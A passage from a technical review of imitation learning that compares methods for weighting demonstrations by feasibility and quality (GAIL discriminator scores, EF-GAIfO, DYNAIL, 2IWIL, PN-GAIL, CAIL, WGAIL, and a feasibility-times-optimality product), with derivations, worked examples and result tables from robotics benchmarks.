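GAIL trains a discriminator to separate the learner's transitions from the demonstrated ones, and Qiu and colleagues use its output as a feasibility score. They train a GAIL policy until it converges, then pass each demonstrated transition through the discriminator. They label the learner's transitions 1 and the demonstrated ones 0, the reverse of the convention used earlier, so a high output $w$ means the transition looks like the learner's own.

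Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the formula given earlier for a fully trained discriminator. With the labels reversed, and with $\mu^\pi$ and $\mu^E$ again the transition's frequencies in the learner's behaviour and in the demonstrations, the discriminator maximises

$$\mu^\pi \log w + \mu^E \log(1-w).$$

Setting the derivative $\mu^\pi/w - \mu^E/(1-w)$ to zero gives

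$$w = \frac{\mu^\pi}{\mu^\pi + \mu^E}.$$

The score therefore compares two frequencies. If the learner makes a transition as often as it appears in the demonstrations, $w = 0.5$. If the learner makes it a ninth as often, $w = (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.1$, even though the transition is feasible. A transition scores 0 only if the learner never makes it, which may be because the learner lacks practice or because it lacks the ability.

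Qiu and colleagues interpret an output close to 1 as meaning that the learner can achieve the transition. Under the formula, however, every transition in a fully feasible dataset scores only 0.5 when the learner imitates the data perfectly. Scores are higher when part of the data is infeasible, because the learner then spends all its time on the feasible part. If a share $\varphi$ of the demonstrated transitions is feasible and the learner reproduces those in the right proportions, each of them scores $1/(1+\varphi)$, which is 0.67 when half are feasible and 0.91 when a tenth are. This variation does little harm, since a well-learned transition always scores between 0.5 and 1.

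Confusing impossible transitions with unpractised ones is more serious. Qiu and colleagues sample transitions for the final training in proportion to $w$, so a transition at 0.5 appears five times as often as one at 0.1. They compute the scores only once, so a transition that the first policy was slow to learn continues to be sampled less often.

Real discriminators also differ from the ideal one. No learner repeats a demonstrated transition exactly, so a network that memorised the demonstrations could score them all near 0. The score works only because a network usually gives similar outputs for similar transitions. How similar the transitions must be depends on the network's size and how long it trains, whereas the inverse-model score has an explicit setting for this tolerance.

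*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes a related failure when an agent learned from an expert with a shorter torso or two disabled legs. Several methods that match frequencies failed to converge or stayed well below the expert's level. A method that compares compressed descriptions of whole stretches of movement reached that level, apparently because it gave partial credit for movements that were similar but not identical.

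### Demonstrators with different habits

Qiu and colleagues' objection to the f-MDP, that a single policy cannot follow two different routes, also applies to a discriminator. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy learns to go left, it makes the left-hand transitions twice as often as the demonstrations do. Those transitions score 0.67, while the right-hand ones score 0. Qiu and colleagues therefore sort the demonstrations into clusters and train a separate policy and discriminator for each cluster. With the two routes in different clusters, both would score 0.5.

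Demonstrations vary in length, so comparing them state by state is awkward. Qiu and colleagues instead train a recurrent network $F$, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to turn a snippet of 15 or 20 steps into a list of 128 numbers. Two snippets from the same demonstration should get similar lists, and snippets from different demonstrations should get dissimilar ones. For a snippet $x$ with partner $x^+$ from the same demonstration, the loss is

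$$-\log \frac{e^{\langle F(x), F(x^+)\rangle}}{e^{\langle F(x), F(x^+)\rangle} + \sum_{x^-} e^{\langle F(x), F(x^-)\rangle}},$$

where the $x^-$ are snippets from other demonstrations and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way. With a similarity of 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each of two other snippets, the loss is 0.64. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10.

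This loss counts two demonstrations as different, and pushes them apart, even when they show the same habit. A second term counteracts this by pulling each list of numbers towards the nearest cluster centre. This term worked with a weight $\lambda$ anywhere between 0.003 and 0.1, but with $\lambda$ above 1 it drew everything into one or two clusters.

The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Qiu and colleagues used five for the MuJoCo bodies and ten for a driving task and a robot arm. Too few clusters gave lower and more variable returns. Extra clusters did not hurt performance, but each needs its own GAIL run, and they concede that hundreds or thousands might require too much computation.

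### How well the discriminator score worked

The MuJoCo tests resemble those for the f-MDP score. The lower half of the table gives final returns.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Gravity | Friction of the feet | Fraction of normal force in front and back leg |
| Learner | 12 | 19.9 | 1, 1 |
| Demonstrators | 15; 9.8; 2; 1 | 24.8; 9.9; 3.9; 1.1 | 1, 0.9; 0.9, 1; 1, 0.05; 0.05, 1 |
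| Demonstrations from each | 10; 10; 250; 250 | 25; 50; 50; 50 | 100; 100; 250; 250 |
| **Plain GAIL** | 1,083 ± 244 | 318 ± 290 | 2,201 ± 502 |
| **f-MDP score** | 1,040 ± 760 | 283 ± 190 | 1,613 ± 409 |
| **Inverse-model score, random data** | 908 ± 191 | 1,688 ± 218 | −327 ± 119 |
| **Inverse-model score, data from a GAIL policy** | 714 ± 82 | 1,703 ± 175 | 1,273 ± 546 |
| **Discriminator score with clusters** | 3,113 ± 413 | 2,077 ± 216 | 3,246 ± 134 |

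The discriminator score performed best on all three bodies, and its advantage grew as the data got worse. With equal numbers of demonstrations from every Hopper demonstrator, its return was 3,259, against 2,926 for plain GAIL. Its return was still 2,890 when the two least suitable demonstrators supplied fifty times as much as the others. On Walker2d, the inverse-model score performed fairly well with the mixture in the table. When the two least suitable demonstrators supplied five times as many demonstrations as the closest one, its return fell to about 340, compared with 1,731 for the discriminator score.

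These results are strong evidence for the whole procedure but weaker evidence for the discriminator, because the f-MDP score lacked its usual separate policy for each demonstrator. Giving the f-MDP score the same clusters would have made the comparison fairer and might have closed much of the gap.

In a separate test in the driving task, the learner's car had to get past two obstacles. The demonstrations came from courses with obstacles of other widths, one of them driven at five times the learner's speed. The discriminator score without clusters gave a higher return than plain GAIL, and clustering improved the return further, so both parts contributed, at least in this task. Clustering the raw snippets with a standard algorithm worked less well than clustering with the trained network.

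The method also had the highest return on a simulated task in which a Panda arm pushes a box across a table. The learner's first and third joints were disabled, and each demonstrator had one disabled joint.

Once trained, the discriminators can score new demonstrations without further attempts by the learner. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Walker2d by training the discriminators on 104 demonstrations, then adding 110 from three demonstrators with other levels of friction. The network assigned each new demonstration to a cluster, and that cluster's discriminator scored it. Further training on the new demonstrations, weighted by these scores, gave a higher return than weighting them by any rival score. This is useful when a dataset keeps growing, but the scores become less reliable as the new movements differ more from the old ones.

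### Measuring familiarity by reconstruction error

Takebayashi and colleagues update the scores throughout training to avoid fixing them too early. Their method, EF-GAIfO, adds a reconstruction model to GAIfO. The model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. They train it only on transitions the learner has made, so it should reconstruct familiar transitions well and unfamiliar ones badly.

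Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy acts, and its transitions go into a store of experience. The policy then trains on rewards from the discriminator.
2. The reconstruction model trains on the learner's transitions.
3. The model tries to rebuild a sample of demonstrated transitions, and each gets a weight according to the error.
4. The discriminator trains on the learner's transitions and on the weighted demonstrations.

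For each number that describes the state, the error $e$ takes the larger of the squared mistakes in the two consecutive states, and then averages over all the numbers. A transition therefore gets a large error if the model rebuilds either state badly. Two thresholds turn the error into a weight, as in the inverse-model score:

$$f_w = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

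where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05, an error of 0.04 gives a weight of 0.25. If the thresholds rise to 0.02 and 0.06, the same error gives 0.5.

Takebayashi and colleagues raise the thresholds during training by setting them from a percentile of the errors on the demonstrations and gradually increasing that percentile. This makes the weights relative, like the f-MDP score. If the upper threshold is at the 30th percentile, for example, then 30% of the demonstrated transitions get a positive weight, however little the learner has done. The learner's experience determines which transitions those are, but their number is set by the schedule, so the final percentile amounts to a guess at how much of the data is feasible.

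Takebayashi and colleagues first tested the method on the simulated point, using two datasets. One had ten each of the slow and fast demonstrations described earlier. The other had ten demonstrations of each of five paths, two of which were feasible. They compared the method with plain GAIfO and with WGAIfO, which is adapted from WGAIL. WGAIL estimates the quality of each demonstration from the discriminator and the policy, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023).

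With two speeds, EF-GAIfO reached the goal in 90% of trials, WGAIfO in 20% and GAIfO in 15%. With five paths, the figures were 100%, 20% and 50%. EF-GAIfO also stayed closer to the feasible demonstrations. Its Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst gap between two paths, was 0.88 with two speeds and 0.16 with five paths, compared with 4.88 and 2.83 for GAIfO.

Each method had 20 training runs with ten trials per run, but those 200 trials are not independent. The 90% success rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across runs, the largest possible for that average, so about 18 policies must have succeeded in every trial and two in none. By the same reasoning, three of GAIfO's 20 policies succeeded, so the difference is still convincing. However, the test heavily penalized infeasible imitation, because a trial ended as soon as the point broke its speed limit.

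The average weights changed as follows:

| | EF-GAIfO, round 100 | EF-GAIfO, round 3,000 | WGAIfO, round 100 | WGAIfO, round 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, feasible | 0.142 | 0.924 | 0.450 | 0.402 |
| Two speeds, infeasible | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
| Five paths, feasible | 0.152 | 0.721 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Five paths, infeasible | 0.0035 | 0.0707 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Takebayashi and colleagues conclude that the estimates distinguish feasible from infeasible demonstrations better as experience accumulates. With two speeds, the difference between the two groups' average estimates grows from 0.13 to 0.78, but their ratio falls from about 9 to 7. With five paths, the ratio falls from about 43 to 10. The estimates therefore already ranked the demonstrations well by round 100, and much of the later change may come from the looser thresholds.

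Giving infeasible demonstrations low weights was not enough for WGAIfO to succeed. By round 3,000 it gave them almost no weight, less than EF-GAIfO did, but it still mostly failed. With five paths it did worse than GAIfO, which uses no weights. One possible explanation is that the average weights hide differences within a path. If the first half of a feasible path has a high weight and the second half almost none, nothing trains the policy to continue to the goal.

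The more realistic test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper, which had to walk about two metres to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations, deliberately including fast approaches and steep tilts of the body. An existing controller moved the legs, and the new policy set the walking speed, the body tilt and when the gripper closed. The robot's experience therefore covered what it could do with that controller, not everything its motors allowed.

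In simulation, with the object at random positions, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 85.8% of trials, GAIfO in 35.4% and WGAIfO in 26.4%. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and each of the others in 6 of 40. Depending on where the object was, success rates ranged from 70% to 80% for EF-GAIfO and from 10% to 30% for the others. The steep tilts received lower weights as training went on. WGAIfO typically failed by tilting so far that the gripper hit the ground and could not close, which is the kind of error a feasibility weight should prevent.

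### The feedback loop

In EF-GAIfO the weights influence what the learner practises, and practice changes the weights. The effect of a weight on the reward follows from the same derivation as before. In the usual convention, where a high $D$ means "demonstrated", an ideal discriminator trained on weighted demonstrations returns $D = f_w\mu^E/(f_w\mu^E + \mu^\pi)$. EF-GAIfO rewards the policy with $-\log(1-D)$, which becomes

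$$\log\!\left(1 + f_w\,\frac{\mu^E}{\mu^\pi}\right).$$

A feasible transition that the learner makes a ninth as often as the demonstrations do gets a reward of 0.82 if its weight is 0.142, the average at round 100 of the two-speed test. At the later average weight of 0.924, the reward rises to 2.23, so the learner has more reason to practise the transition. If the weight is 0, the reward is 0, however rarely the learner makes the transition.

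When the loop works, it extends the learner's abilities step by step. Once the learner masters the first stretch of a path, the model's reconstruction error on the next stretch falls, so that stretch gets more weight and the learner begins to practise it. At round 100, only a limited region of the point's demonstrations had high weights, but by round 3,000 a larger part of the feasible ones did.

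The loop can also get stuck. If a feasible movement is unlike anything the learner has done, its weight is 0, so the learner gets no reward for trying it and the reconstruction model is never trained on it. This might happen with a backflip for a walking robot, since the mid-air positions resemble nothing in its experience. Random exploration might eventually get the loop unstuck, as might the rising thresholds, which admit the next most familiar demonstrations on schedule even if the learner has made no progress.

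But looser thresholds also admit infeasible demonstrations, and giving these a small weight reduces the reward for imitating them less than proportionally. Suppose the learner makes transitions close to an infeasible one a thousandth as often as the demonstrations do, and the discriminator treats them as the same. Without weighting, the reward for these transitions is 6.9. A weight of 0.141 reduces it only to 5.0, because the reward depends on the logarithm of the weight. Only a weight of exactly 0 removes the incentive to imitate them, which is a good reason to clip. EF-GAIfO did well although its infeasible demonstrations ended with an average weight of 0.141, possibly because that average combined many zeros with a few higher values.

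The loop also relies on reconstruction error being a good measure of unfamiliarity. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from its training data, and they find similar behaviour in nonlinear ones. In their simplest example, the training points lie along a diagonal line, and the network learns to reconstruct any point further along it. Likewise, a model trained on slow steps could learn the relation between position and speed well enough to reconstruct steps beyond the speed limit, which would give infeasible demonstrations full weight. The low weights for the fast demonstrations suggest that this was not a major problem for the point agent.

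Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, likewise caution against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Several reliably flagged disturbed observations, but changes in how the lander responded to its actions remained hard to detect. This is discouraging because a feasibility score has to detect differences in dynamics.

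Scoring by resemblance also risks favouring clumsy demonstrations while the learner is clumsy. The closest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data without further trials and sometimes borrows data from another body. Methods for this mostly judge the borrowed data by how closely its transitions match the learner's, according to *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures the mismatch separately within clusters of the data.

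*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter based only on dynamics can discard the most helpful examples. The learner, a Hopper, had 500,000 samples of random movement by its own body and 500,000 of expert movement by a Hopper with a larger head. Keeping the quarter that best matched the learner's dynamics correctly selected samples from its own body, but these were all random movements, and the resulting policy scored 39. A filter that also measured how good the movements were kept some of each kind, and its policy scored 67.

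### Penalising the difference in dynamics instead

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, also train classifiers on the learner's experience, but they do not score demonstrations. Their method, DYNAIL, gives every demonstration full weight and changes the learner's reward to

$$\log D - \log(1-D) + \eta\,\Phi(s,a,s'), \qquad \Phi = \log p_E(s' \mid s,a) - \log p(s' \mid s,a).$$

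Here $p_E$ is the demonstrator's dynamics, $p$ is the learner's, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the added term. $\Phi$ is negative when action $a$ is more likely to lead to $s'$ under the learner's dynamics than under the demonstrator's.

Neither $p_E$ nor $p$ is known, so DYNAIL estimates $\Phi$ with two classifiers. One receives $(s,a,s')$ and the other only $(s,a)$, and each estimates the probability, $q_{sas}$ or $q_{sa}$, that its input came from the demonstrator:

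$$\Phi = \log\frac{q_{sas}}{1-q_{sas}} - \log\frac{q_{sa}}{1-q_{sa}}.$$

The first term reflects differences both in how often the agents take the action in that state and in where the action leads. Subtracting the second term removes the difference in frequency and leaves the difference in dynamics. For example, suppose the learner is an ant-like robot with a disabled leg, and it lurches to one side when it pushes off. If both agents push off in that state equally often, $q_{sa} = 0.5$. If the lurch is four times as common for the learner as for the demonstrator, $q_{sas} = 0.2$. Then $\Phi = \log 0.25 - 0 = -1.39$, and with $\eta = 1$ the lurch lowers the learner's reward by 1.39. Over many transitions, the penalty steers the learner towards situations in which its body responds as the demonstrator's would.

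A feasibility score depends on whether the learner could make the demonstrator's transitions, whereas $\Phi$ depends on whether the demonstrator could have made the learner's. DYNAIL's theory assumes that if an action can take the learner to some state, the same action could take the demonstrator there too. Liu and colleagues concede that this assumption may fail in deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, and in practice they limit the size of $\Phi$.

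In DYNAIL's main test, ants with one or two disabled legs learned from 40 demonstrations by an intact ant. DYNAIL beat behaviour cloning, GAIfO and four other methods, and its lead was larger with two disabled legs than with one. It also led in tests on three other bodies with a broken joint, a HalfCheetah with an obstacle behind it, and a quadruped on a slippery floor. In the obstacle test, it also beat a policy trained on the true reward. That policy tended to run backwards into the obstacle, while DYNAIL's learner had learned to run forwards from the demonstrations.

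In each task, all the demonstrations came from one competent body, so the tests do not show how DYNAIL would handle a dataset made up mostly of movements the learner cannot reproduce. The method would not reduce the influence of such movements, because the discriminator receives every demonstration at full weight. The classifiers also need the demonstrator's actions in the same form as the learner's, which rules out recordings of people and rules out the seven-joint arm as a teacher for the three-joint one. DYNAIL is a better fit for a robot that has lost a joint and can learn from recordings of itself made before the damage.

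## Turning scores into training weights and combining them with task quality

A feasibility score affects training only by changing how much a demonstration counts. The standard method for this weighting comes from research on demonstrations of mixed quality, where the demonstrator and learner have the same body and differ only in how well they do the task.

### Weighting by confidence

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, observe that a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it, so judging demonstrations can be cheaper than collecting perfect ones. They treat the state-action pairs $x$ in the data as a mixture,

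$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{opt}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}(x),$$

where a share $\alpha$ comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. The confidence $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\, p(x),$$

so a weight of $r/\alpha$ on every pair makes the mixture count as if it were all optimal. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair with $r = 0.9$ gets a weight of 2.7 and one with $r = 0.1$ gets 0.3. The weights average 1, because $\alpha$ is also the average confidence. In GAIL, with a high $D$ again meaning "demonstrated", the discriminator then maximises

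$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\!\left[\frac{r}{\alpha}\log D\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D)\big].$$

Labelling every pair would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues label only some of them and offer two ways to use the rest. Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) trains a classifier to predict the missing confidences and then runs GAIL with the weights. Because the classifier's errors carry over into the imitation, they also propose IC-GAIL, which doesn't use a classifier. IC-GAIL blends the learner's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the data, in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and trains the learner until the discriminator cannot distinguish this blend from the whole dataset. The blend can match the dataset only if the learner behaves like the optimal policy. A small $\alpha$ gives the learner a weak training signal, so in practice Wu and colleagues raise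 the learner's share to 0.7. This biases the objective, but IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal policies in four tasks.

In MuJoCo tests of 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, an optimal policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and 20% of the pairs had labels. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a wide margin on most bodies and by less on Walker2d. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL reached higher final performance. Weighted GAIL trained only on the labelled pairs did much worse, so the unlabelled data helped. The labels came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, which is probably more consistent than a person would be. Adding random noise to the labels did little harm on Ant, a four-legged body.

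Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PN-GAIL*, found two weaknesses in 2IWIL. One is that it can favour a poor action over a good one if demonstrators take the poor action more often. Suppose that in some state they take a poor action, with confidence 0.2, five times as often as a good one, with confidence 0.8. The poor action's total weight is proportional to $5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$ and the good one's to 0.8, so the discriminator favours the poor action.

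If the confidences were exact probabilities, this would be correct, because Bayes' rule would imply that the optimal policy takes the first action more often. The objection applies when the labels measure quality instead, as in the Pendulum task, where the labels were normalised rewards and PN-GAIL had its most striking success. Feasibility scores are also not such probabilities, so many low-scoring demonstrations can outweigh a few good ones in the same way.

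PN-GAIL treats each demonstrated pair as partly a negative example, by adding $\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[(1-r)\log(1-D)]$ to the discriminator's objective and replacing the weight $r/\alpha$ with $r$. This caps a pair's reward at $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.22 for the poor action and 1.61 for the good one, however common the poor action is. With 2IWIL the reward has no upper limit.

The other weakness is in 2IWIL's classifier. For a labelled pair, its loss is

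$$r\,\ell(g) + (1 - r - \beta)\,\ell(-g),$$

where $g$ is the classifier's output, $\ell$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises, and $\beta$ is the unlabelled share of the data. With 20% labelled, $\beta = 0.8$, so the second coefficient is negative whenever $r$ exceeds 0.2. The classifier can then lower its loss without limit by becoming ever more certain that the pair is optimal. PN-GAIL adds a balancing term, which reduced the average error of the predicted confidences in all six tasks, from 0.213 to 0.056 on Ant, for example. PN-GAIL had the highest return in every task, and its performance on Ant fell only slightly when the labelled share dropped from 20% to 1%.

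### Getting by with fewer labels

A person may find it easier to rank two demonstrations than to give either a number. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, ranked 5% of the trajectories, which on a simple arm-reaching task meant 10 out of 200. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight for every state-action pair by repeating three steps:

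1. Take a trial training step with the current weights. The training method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also yields a reward function.
2. Check whether this reward function ranks the labelled trajectories correctly, and shift the weights in the direction that reduces the errors.
3. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

The ranking loss in step 2 is 0 for a pair in the right order. If the better trajectory has an estimated return of 3 and the worse one has 5, the loss is 2.

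CAIL had the highest average return in all four environments. Its lead over the closest rival was statistically significant on the reaching task ($p \approx 5\times10^{-6}$) and on a real robot arm ($p = 0.021$), but not on Ant ($p = 0.14$) or a simulated arm ($p = 0.097$). When Zhang and colleagues removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data, the lead on Ant became significant ($p = 0.0067$). 2IWIL was at a disadvantage in these tests because its confidences were evenly spaced numbers derived from the rankings.

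Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, do without labels. Their method is WGAIL, from which Takebayashi and colleagues adapted their WGAIfO baseline. It computes the weight from quantities that GAIL already has:

$$w(s,a) = \left[\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}\;\pi(a\mid s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner takes the demonstrated action, and $\beta$ is now a setting that evens out the weights. With $D = 0.8$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the weight is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.41$. If $\pi$ were 0.05, the weight would be about 0.45. The derivation assumes that a pair should count more the better its action is than the demonstrator's average in that state, and it estimates that advantage with the formula above.

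In a test on Ant with three demonstrators of increasing skill, the average weights correctly rose from 0.007 to 0.141 to 0.587. When half of the demonstrations were optimal, WGAIL's ant travelled 182 units, compared with 114 for GAIL and 130 for 2IWIL. But when an eighth or less were optimal, WGAIL and GAIL both failed. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that a method which estimates confidence from its own training can collapse if bad data spoils that training. This is a worry for feasibility scoring, because datasets in this field often contain only a small share of useful demonstrations. Their alternative treats the demonstrations as unlabelled and adjusts the discriminator on the assumption that a fixed share of them resembles the learner's current behaviour, so it doesn't estimate a confidence for each one.

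Confidence labels can also come from another robot. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) uses demonstrations with confidence labels from a source robot and unlabelled ones from the learner's own body. One network learns to translate the source robot's state-action pairs into a common code and to predict confidence from that code. A second network learns to translate the learner's pairs into the same code, with discriminators checking that encoded sequences of various lengths look alike for the two robots.

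In their tests, a seven-joint arm supplied the labels for a five-joint arm that had to reach the centre of a plate. In the easier setting, the learner succeeded in 92.8% of trials, compared with 42.8% for GAIL and 100% with true labels. In a harder setting, where the state descriptions of the two arms were difficult to align, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 21.2% and 59.6%. A competing method that translates between the two bodies reached 49.5% in the harder setting, but with spreads of 8 and 15 points across runs, its difference from 52.4% is too small to mean much.

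### Optimal for which body?

The confidence $r$ depends on which policy is optimal, which in turn depends on the body. For the seven-joint arm, the best way to shelve the book may be a quick swing around the stack, and the second best a slower route over the top. A labeller who judges by that arm's standards might give the swing 0.9 and the route over the top 0.2. Since both have the same $\alpha$, the swing gets 4.5 times the weight, and training pushes the three-joint arm hardest toward the route it cannot follow.

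None of the methods that reduce labeling solves this problem. A ranking by return also puts the swing first, and Zhang and colleagues state that CAIL requires the demonstrator and learner to have the same dynamics. WGAIL needs the probability that the learner takes the demonstrated action, which is undefined if the action has seven commands and the learner has three joints. Confidence transfer can use a different body only as a source of labels, and the learner still imitates demonstrations from its own body. It also assumes that every action of one robot has a counterpart on the other, an assumption that infeasible demonstrations violate.

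### Multiplying feasibility by optimality

Cao and Sadigh therefore score the two properties separately and multiply them:

$$w(\xi) = w_f(\xi) \times w_o(\xi).$$

Here $w_f$ is the feasibility score from replaying the demonstration $\xi$ with an inverse dynamics model, and $w_o$ is the optimality score. Multiplying the scores keeps the weight low if either one is low. The quick swing, with $w_f = 0.1$ and $w_o = 1$, gets a weight of 0.1, whereas averaging would give it 0.55.

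The optimality score compares a demonstration's return $\eta_\xi$ with the best return from a similar starting state:

$$w_o(\xi) = e^{-\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \Delta = f_{\text{rec}}(s_0) - \eta_\xi, \qquad f_{\text{rec}}(s_0) = \max_{\substack{w_f(\xi')>0\\ |s_0'-s_0|<\delta}} \eta_{\xi'}.$$

Here $f_{\text{rec}}$ is the highest return among demonstrations that start within distance $\delta$ of $s_0$ and have a positive feasibility score. $\Delta$ is how far the demonstration's own return falls below $f_{\text{rec}}$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score drops as this shortfall grows.

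Suppose some cars start close to their goal and others far away. The best return is 90 from the near start and 40 from the far one, and each start also has a poor demonstration that earns 30 less. Let $\sigma = 20$.

| | Return | Score against the best return overall | Score against the best return from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near start, best | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Near start, poor | 60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
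| Far start, best | 40 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Far start, poor | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |

Without the correction, a poor demonstration from the easy start counts seven times as much as the best one from the difficult start, so the learner gets almost no training in driving from far away. It also matters that only feasible demonstrations set the standard. If the standard were a return of 80 that a faster car earned from the far start by a route the learner cannot take, the best demonstration the learner can reproduce from there would score only 0.14.

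The correction assumes that nearby starting states have similar best returns. Cao and Sadigh point out that this fails when a wall separates two neighbouring positions. The score is also relative to neighbouring demonstrations, so a feasible demonstration with no neighbours gets an optimality score of 1 even if it is very poor. Computing it requires the return of every demonstration, which is more information than the few rankings CAIL uses, although the learner never needs the reward function itself.

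### How well the product worked

Cao and Sadigh tested the method in five environments, with 1,000 demonstrations in each. The demonstrations came from three sources: an optimal policy for the learner's own body, a policy for that body after only ten rounds of training, and an optimal policy for a different body. For the swimmer, the ant and the Panda arm, the shares were 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%, so only 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations were both feasible and good. For Reacher, an arm with a single joint, they were 5%, 90% and 5%, and for a driving task they were 30%, 60% and 10%.

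The table gives average final returns. "Raw return" means an optimality score without the correction for starting states. The swimmer, ant and Panda tasks don't need that correction because their returns hardly depend on the starting state.

| Learner | Plain GAIL | 2IWIL | Feasibility only | Raw return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, turns clockwise | −123 | −135 | −122 | −112 | −94 |
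| Reacher, turns anticlockwise | −128 | −119 | −121 | −119 | −91 |
| Slow car | −6,218 | −5,189 | −7,364 | −4,812 | −654 |
| Fast car | −6,232 | −5,632 | −7,188 | −5,913 | −1,429 |
| Swimmer, back joint fixed | 20 | 74 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint fixed | 12 | 124 | 0.3 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs along x-axis | −48 | −247 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs along y-axis | 1,152 | 1,449 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
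| Panda arm, simulated | −1,415 | −1,148 | −1,412 | −1,124 | −979 |
| Panda arm, real | −1,177 | −915 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

The product had the highest average on every task. On the second ant, its lead over feasibility alone was small, and its spread of ±412 was several times that lead. Its lead was very large on the driving task, where the starting position strongly affects the return.

Weighting by feasibility alone was rarely much better than no weighting, because it keeps poor demonstrations that the learner can reproduce. On the swimmer, a perfect feasibility filter would leave 505 demonstrations, 495 of them poor. A perfect optimality filter would also leave 505, 495 of them from the wrong body, but the scores based on return did much better. So poor demonstrations did more damage in this test than infeasible ones. Cao and Sadigh give the same explanation for 2IWIL's good results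 on the swimmer.

Comparing the product with the raw return on the swimmer, ant and Panda tasks shows the value of the feasibility score. Adding feasibility nearly doubled the return of the swimmer with a fixed back joint and almost tripled the first ant's, but it improved the other swimmer's return by only about a tenth. On Reacher and the driving task, Cao and Sadigh could not remove feasibility by itself because the correction for starting states uses it.

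When Cao and Sadigh raised the share of perfect swimmer demonstrations far enough, plain GAIL also learned the optimal policy. They had to match $\sigma$ to the scale of the returns, using values from 40 for the swimmer to 500 for the ant. A badly chosen $\sigma$ severely reduced performance.

### Where the weights enter training

In behaviour cloning, each example's error gets a weight:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big).$$

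*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) uses this form for a robot that learns to insert a pipette from human demonstrations. An inverse dynamics model supplies the missing actions, and each step's weight is its feasibility.

With squared error, the policy learns the weighted average of the actions demonstrated in a state. Suppose that in front of the stack of books, one feasible demonstration with weight 1 raises the gripper at 10 centimetres per second, and ten infeasible ones with weight 0.1 each don't raise it at all. The policy learns to raise the gripper at 5 centimetres per second, which may be too slow to clear the books. In a state that only infeasible demonstrations visit, a small weight has little effect, because a flexible network still fits their actions when there are no others to fit.

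In adversarial methods, such as 2IWIL and the method of Takebayashi and colleagues, the weight multiplies the demonstration term of the discriminator's objective.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common way to infer a reward, assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to choose a trajectory the higher its reward $R_\theta(\xi)$. With weights and deterministic dynamics, training maximises

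$$\sum_i w_i\big[R_\theta(\xi_i) - \log Z(\theta)\big],$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{R_\theta(\xi)}$ over all the trajectories the learner could make. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent near the books, the maximum is where the learner's average features equal the weighted average in the demonstrations. Say that feasible routes spend 10% of their time near the books and infeasible ones 50%, and that each group carries half of the total weight. The inferred reward then leads the learner to spend 30% of its time near the books, three times as much as on the routes it should copy. Dropping the infeasible routes would prevent this, at the price of whatever they reveal about the goal.

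### Filtering or weighting

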